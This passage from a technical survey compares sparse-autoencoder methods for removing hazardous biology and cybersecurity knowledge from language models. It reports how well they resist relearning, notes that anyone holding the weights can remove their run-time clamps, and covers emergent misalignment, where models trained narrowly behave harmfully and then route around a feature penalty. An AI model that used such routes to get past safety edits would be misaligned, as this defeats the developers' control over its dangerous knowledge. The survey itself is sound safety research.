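CRISP's loss stops at zero, so these results make it surprising that CRISP works at all.

One likely reason is that Farrell and colleagues zeroed one feature at one layer, and later layers can add the same concept back. Suppose a feature contributes 5 units of a virus signal at layer 9, and later layers add another 6. Setting the feature to zero leaves 6 units at the end. Clamping it to −6 cancels the later contributions and leaves none. CRISP measures features at up to 13 layers, so a virus signal that reappears later raises its loss. It can also suppress up to 130 features in the Llama biology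 run, which leaves fewer related features that can represent the concept.

This explanation could be tested by clamping all of CRISP's chosen features to zero at all 13 layers of the original Llama model as it answers the WMDP questions. If the score falls from 68% to near CRISP's 31%, zero is a low enough clamp value when the edit covers enough features and layers. If the score hardly falls, CRISP's adapter must be doing something besides switching those features off, such as weakening the hidden state in general.

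If negative values turn out to be necessary, fine-tuning could still provide them. The developer would train the adapter to reproduce the clamped hidden states on target text:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_{\text{target}}}\!\left[\Big\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta(t) - \Big(\mathbf{h}_0(t) - \sum_{i \in S,\; a_i(t) > 0} (a_i(t) + c)\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $a_i(t)$ comes from the original model. This has the same form as RMU's loss, but each token gets its own target, which differs from the original state only along the chosen features' writing directions. The edit would then be permanent. It would probably also inherit the side effects of negative clamping.

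### Deciding when to intervene

A fixed clamp acts on every token where a chosen feature is active, including tokens in harmless text. Later methods try to reduce the resulting damage by intervening less often.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions of conditional clamping on Gemma-2-2B. Clamp Prime works like a fixed clamp but ignores activations below a small threshold. Refusal Clamp uses the chosen features only as a trigger. When one exceeds the threshold, it sets a different feature, whose label concerns refusal, to −500.

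The benign questions in their test cover history, geography, human ageing and computer science.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | Benign questions (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance benign accuracy the model keeps by the share of above-chance WMDP accuracy it loses. Refusal Clamp's lead over RMU is too small to mean much with about 1,300 WMDP questions and 725 benign ones, and Refusal Clamp lost more accuracy on the benign questions.

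The name Refusal Clamp is also odd, because setting a refusal feature to a large negative value should push the model away from refusing. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the clamped model produced gibberish. The clamp seems to disrupt the model's output rather than make it refuse, and the virus features only trigger the clamp.

#### Dynamic guardrails

Muhamed and colleagues make that decision for a whole input at a time. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), chooses features by their squared activations, much as SSPU does. For an input $x$ with $|x|$ tokens, it computes the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active:

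$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i(t) > 0 \text{ for some } i \in S\big].$$

DSG intervenes if $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on benign text. It then sets every chosen feature to $-c$ on every token, even where the feature was inactive. For example, if the chosen features are active on 12 tokens of a 40-token question, $\rho$ is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, DSG would clamp all the chosen features on all 40 tokens. The best settings for biology used 20 features and $c = 500$.

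Muhamed and colleagues prove that no other rule catches more target text at the same false-alarm rate, but they assume that $\rho$ contains all the useful evidence about which kind of text the input is. Real text is unlikely to satisfy this assumption exactly, because which features are active matters as well as how often they are active.

The comparison used gemma-2-2b-it and required each method to keep at least 99% of the original benign score. The original model scores 100% because of how the questions were filtered.

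| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed clamping | 59.2 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 26.7 |

DSG scores close to chance on both subjects, and its MT-Bench score didn't fall. RMU's 88% is probably a poor guide to what RMU can do, because in SSPU's tests on the same model, RMU brought the full cybersecurity score almost to chance and lowered MMLU by less than a point.

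The benign questions also make DSG's task easier. In the biology test, they cover history, geography, computer science and human ageing, which rarely activate virus features. The threshold comes from WikiText, so it doesn't limit false alarms on harmless biology. A question about how the immune system fights a virus could easily exceed it, and DSG would then clamp the whole question. CRISP's tests are harder in this respect because they include related biology.

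One version of DSG needs no target or benign text. Muhamed and colleagues searched Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", took 20 features for each, and got better results than RMU and fixed clamping. Labels may therefore be good enough for a broad subject, even if many are inaccurate. However, they chose the threshold by comparing benchmark results for several values, so this version still needs some test questions.

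During fine-tuning on the WMDP biology test questions, the RMU model's score rose quickly, while a model with DSG active stayed near chance for about six passes through the data. The training data contained the answers, so this experiment tests whether the guardrail can block newly taught answers, not whether the old knowledge survived. This matters for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where customers can't remove the guardrail.

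#### Replacing the answer

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) introduces ARIA, a method that uses SAE features only to detect when a model is discussing the target subject, without editing them. ARIA summarises each feature by how often it is active, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier turns these summaries into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, ARIA replaces the model's response with "I don't know."

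On WMDP cybersecurity questions, this reduced the accuracy of two small models from about 32% to 0%, while their MMLU scores fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The 0% score is far below chance because "I don't know" never counts as a correct choice. It shows that the classifier flagged essentially every question the model would have answered correctly, but it isn't evidence about what knowledge the model contains.

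ARIA remained effective when Li and colleagues reworded the questions, fine-tuned the models further or sampled 64 answers to each question. Accuracy never exceeded 0.25% in these tests, all of which left the classifier in place.

They traced some false alarms to features for answering style. One responds to openings such as "The correct answer is", which are common in the target examples but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The classifier is therefore detecting the benchmark's style as well as its subject. The main comparisons are all with methods that change weights, so they don't show whether an SAE detects the subject better than an ordinary text classifier would.

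On TOFU, ARIA did worst on a test of whether a model resembles one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. This isn't surprising, since a model that refuses to answer is different from one that doesn't know the answer.

#### What clamping costs

None of these methods trains the language model, and a developer can undo any of them by switching it off. But they all need at least part of the SAE at run time. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature can be computed separately, so reading and writing 20 features in a 2,304-dimensional model takes about 92,000 multiplications per token. Running the whole 16,384-feature SAE takes about 75 million, which is still only a few percent of the computation in a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The added computation grows with wider SAEs and more layers. Li and colleagues wrote custom GPU code to overlap this work with text generation, and measured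 almost no added delay.

The serious limitation of these methods is that anyone who has the weights can easily remove the clamp, as Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge, so the methods suit only a model behind a company's own interface. The same limitation applies to SCALPEL.

### Editing the weights directly

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) presents PISCES, a method that edits a model permanently without fine-tuning. PISCES changes the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of these vectors, so an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also split each vector into features.

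PISCES finds candidate features by the words their writing directions most promote or suppress. A feature is a candidate if most of those words concern the target, and a person then checks the list. For each chosen feature $f$, let $\hat{m}_f$ be its largest value in any neuron vector in the layer. In every neuron vector where the feature's value is at least $\tau\hat{m}_f$, PISCES changes that value to $-\mu\hat{m}_f$ and rebuilds the vector from its features.

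Suppose $\hat{m}_f = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, and one neuron's vector contains 0.9 of a virus feature. PISCES changes this to −0.5. When the neuron's activation is 2, it used to add 1.8 units of the feature and now subtracts 1.0. If neurons below the threshold together still add 1.0, the total is zero, so here too a negative value offsets contributions that the edit missed.

The same neuron also subtracts 1.0 whenever its activation is 2 in a harmless leaflet about vaccination. PISCES can treat the two contexts differently only through the neuron's activation. Ashuach and colleagues describe this as a main difference from CRISP.

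Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, with open-ended questions. Every figure in the table is a percentage of the original model's score. For the last column, they fine-tuned each altered model on text about the concept, after removing passages that answered the test questions.

| Model | Method | Target | Similar topics | MMLU | Target after relearning |
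|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are indistinguishable before relearning, but PISCES does much better afterwards. This is the best evidence for direct edits. However, relearning restored about 43% of what PISCES had removed from Gemma and 63% of what it had removed from Llama, which means much of the knowledge was still in the models.

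PISCES may resist relearning better than CRISP because it acts in every context. After CRISP training, a virus feature should still activate on benign text, so later training might only need to restore that activation on target text. This explanation is untested, and neither paper compares the two methods.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that PISCES needs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations to remove one concept from Gemma, compared with $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ for RMU. Removing further concepts with PISCES takes almost no additional compute, because the words already found for each feature can be reused. These estimates exclude the compute used to train the SAEs and the time people spend checking features.

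PISCES's results depended on finding good features. It did well on golf and baseball, which have clear features of their own, and badly on uranium. The model also tended to lose more general knowledge when a concept needed more features, probably because rebuilding each vector through the SAE adds a small error. Expert virology is much broader than golf, so it could be a difficult target for this method.

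### Controlling what fine-tuning teaches

CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses features to guide fine-tuning, but as Ashuach and colleagues point out, it aims to prevent unintended generalisation, not to remove knowledge. It ablates chosen concepts while a model learns a new task, so that the model has to learn the task without them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, pursue the same aim with a loss much like CRISP's. They study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad financial advice, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Their penalty applies when training raises a chosen feature above its value in the original model:

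$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\sum_{i \in S}\text{ReLU}\big(a_i(\mathbf{h}_\theta(t)) - a_i(\mathbf{h}_0(t))\big)^2\right].$$

For features that fall as the model becomes misaligned, they reverse the sign of the difference.

They choose a feature only if amplifying it makes the original model misbehave and suppressing it improves a misaligned copy. CRISP has no comparable test, although a developer could check, before training on each candidate feature, whether suppressing it lowers WMDP scores.

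The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. But with much longer training, the misalignment could return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had begun to use other features or layers that the penalty didn't cover.

This shows that training can get around a feature penalty even while the penalty is active. Someone who fine-tunes a CRISP model on virology has an easier task because no penalty remains.

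### Detection without steering in image models

Work on image generators suggests SAEs may be better at finding a concept than at removing it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examined four SAE-based methods that erase an object by giving its features negative values or subtracting its feature directions. Weak edits often left the object in the picture, while strong ones filled the picture with visual defects. At typical strengths, 19% to 84% of the altered activation values fell outside the range the original model produces.

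They kept the same SAEs but used them only to find the parts of the image that contained the object, then replaced the hidden states there with states from elsewhere in the same image. The table shows the share of images with visible defects, according to an automated judge. SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE are earlier SAE methods, and the last row uses an SAE for a different image generator.

| Method | Steering (%) | Replacement (%) |
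|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0 | 8.0 |

Replacement removed objects slightly less often than steering did for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, but more often for G-SAE. When people had a preference between SAEmnesia images with and without replacement, they chose replacement 95.5% of the time. However, *PEAK* (2026) reports precise and persistent erasure guided by SAE features, so the problem may lie in these particular forms of steering.

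The finding doesn't transfer directly to text. An image of a horse usually contains background that can replace the horse, but a sentence about viral replication has no spare tokens to replace its subject. ARIA comes closest to the same approach, since it detects the subject and then substitutes a fixed reply.

CRISP is less prone to this problem than a negative clamp, but its loss of fluency on target text could be a milder form of the same damage.

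### Comparing the methods

The table compares methods for removing knowledge from language models. CAFT and *BLOCK-EM* are not included because they control new learning.

| Method | Persistence in released weights | Reversibility | Sensitivity to context | Run-time cost | Need for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clamping | None | Switch it off | Acts on each token where a chosen feature is active | Small for a few features | Target and benign text |
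| DSG | None | Switch it off | Judges the whole input | Small for a few features | Target and benign text, or feature labels and a tuned threshold |
| ARIA | None | Switch it off | Judges the prompt and the response so far | Almost none with special code | Target and benign examples, plus general text for the SAE |
| PISCES | Yes | Restore the original weights | Only through each neuron's activation | None | No training text, but people check the features |
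| CRISP | Yes, once merged | Detach the adapter, or restore the original weights after merging | Learned from target and benign text | None once merged | Target and benign text, plus a few coherence examples |
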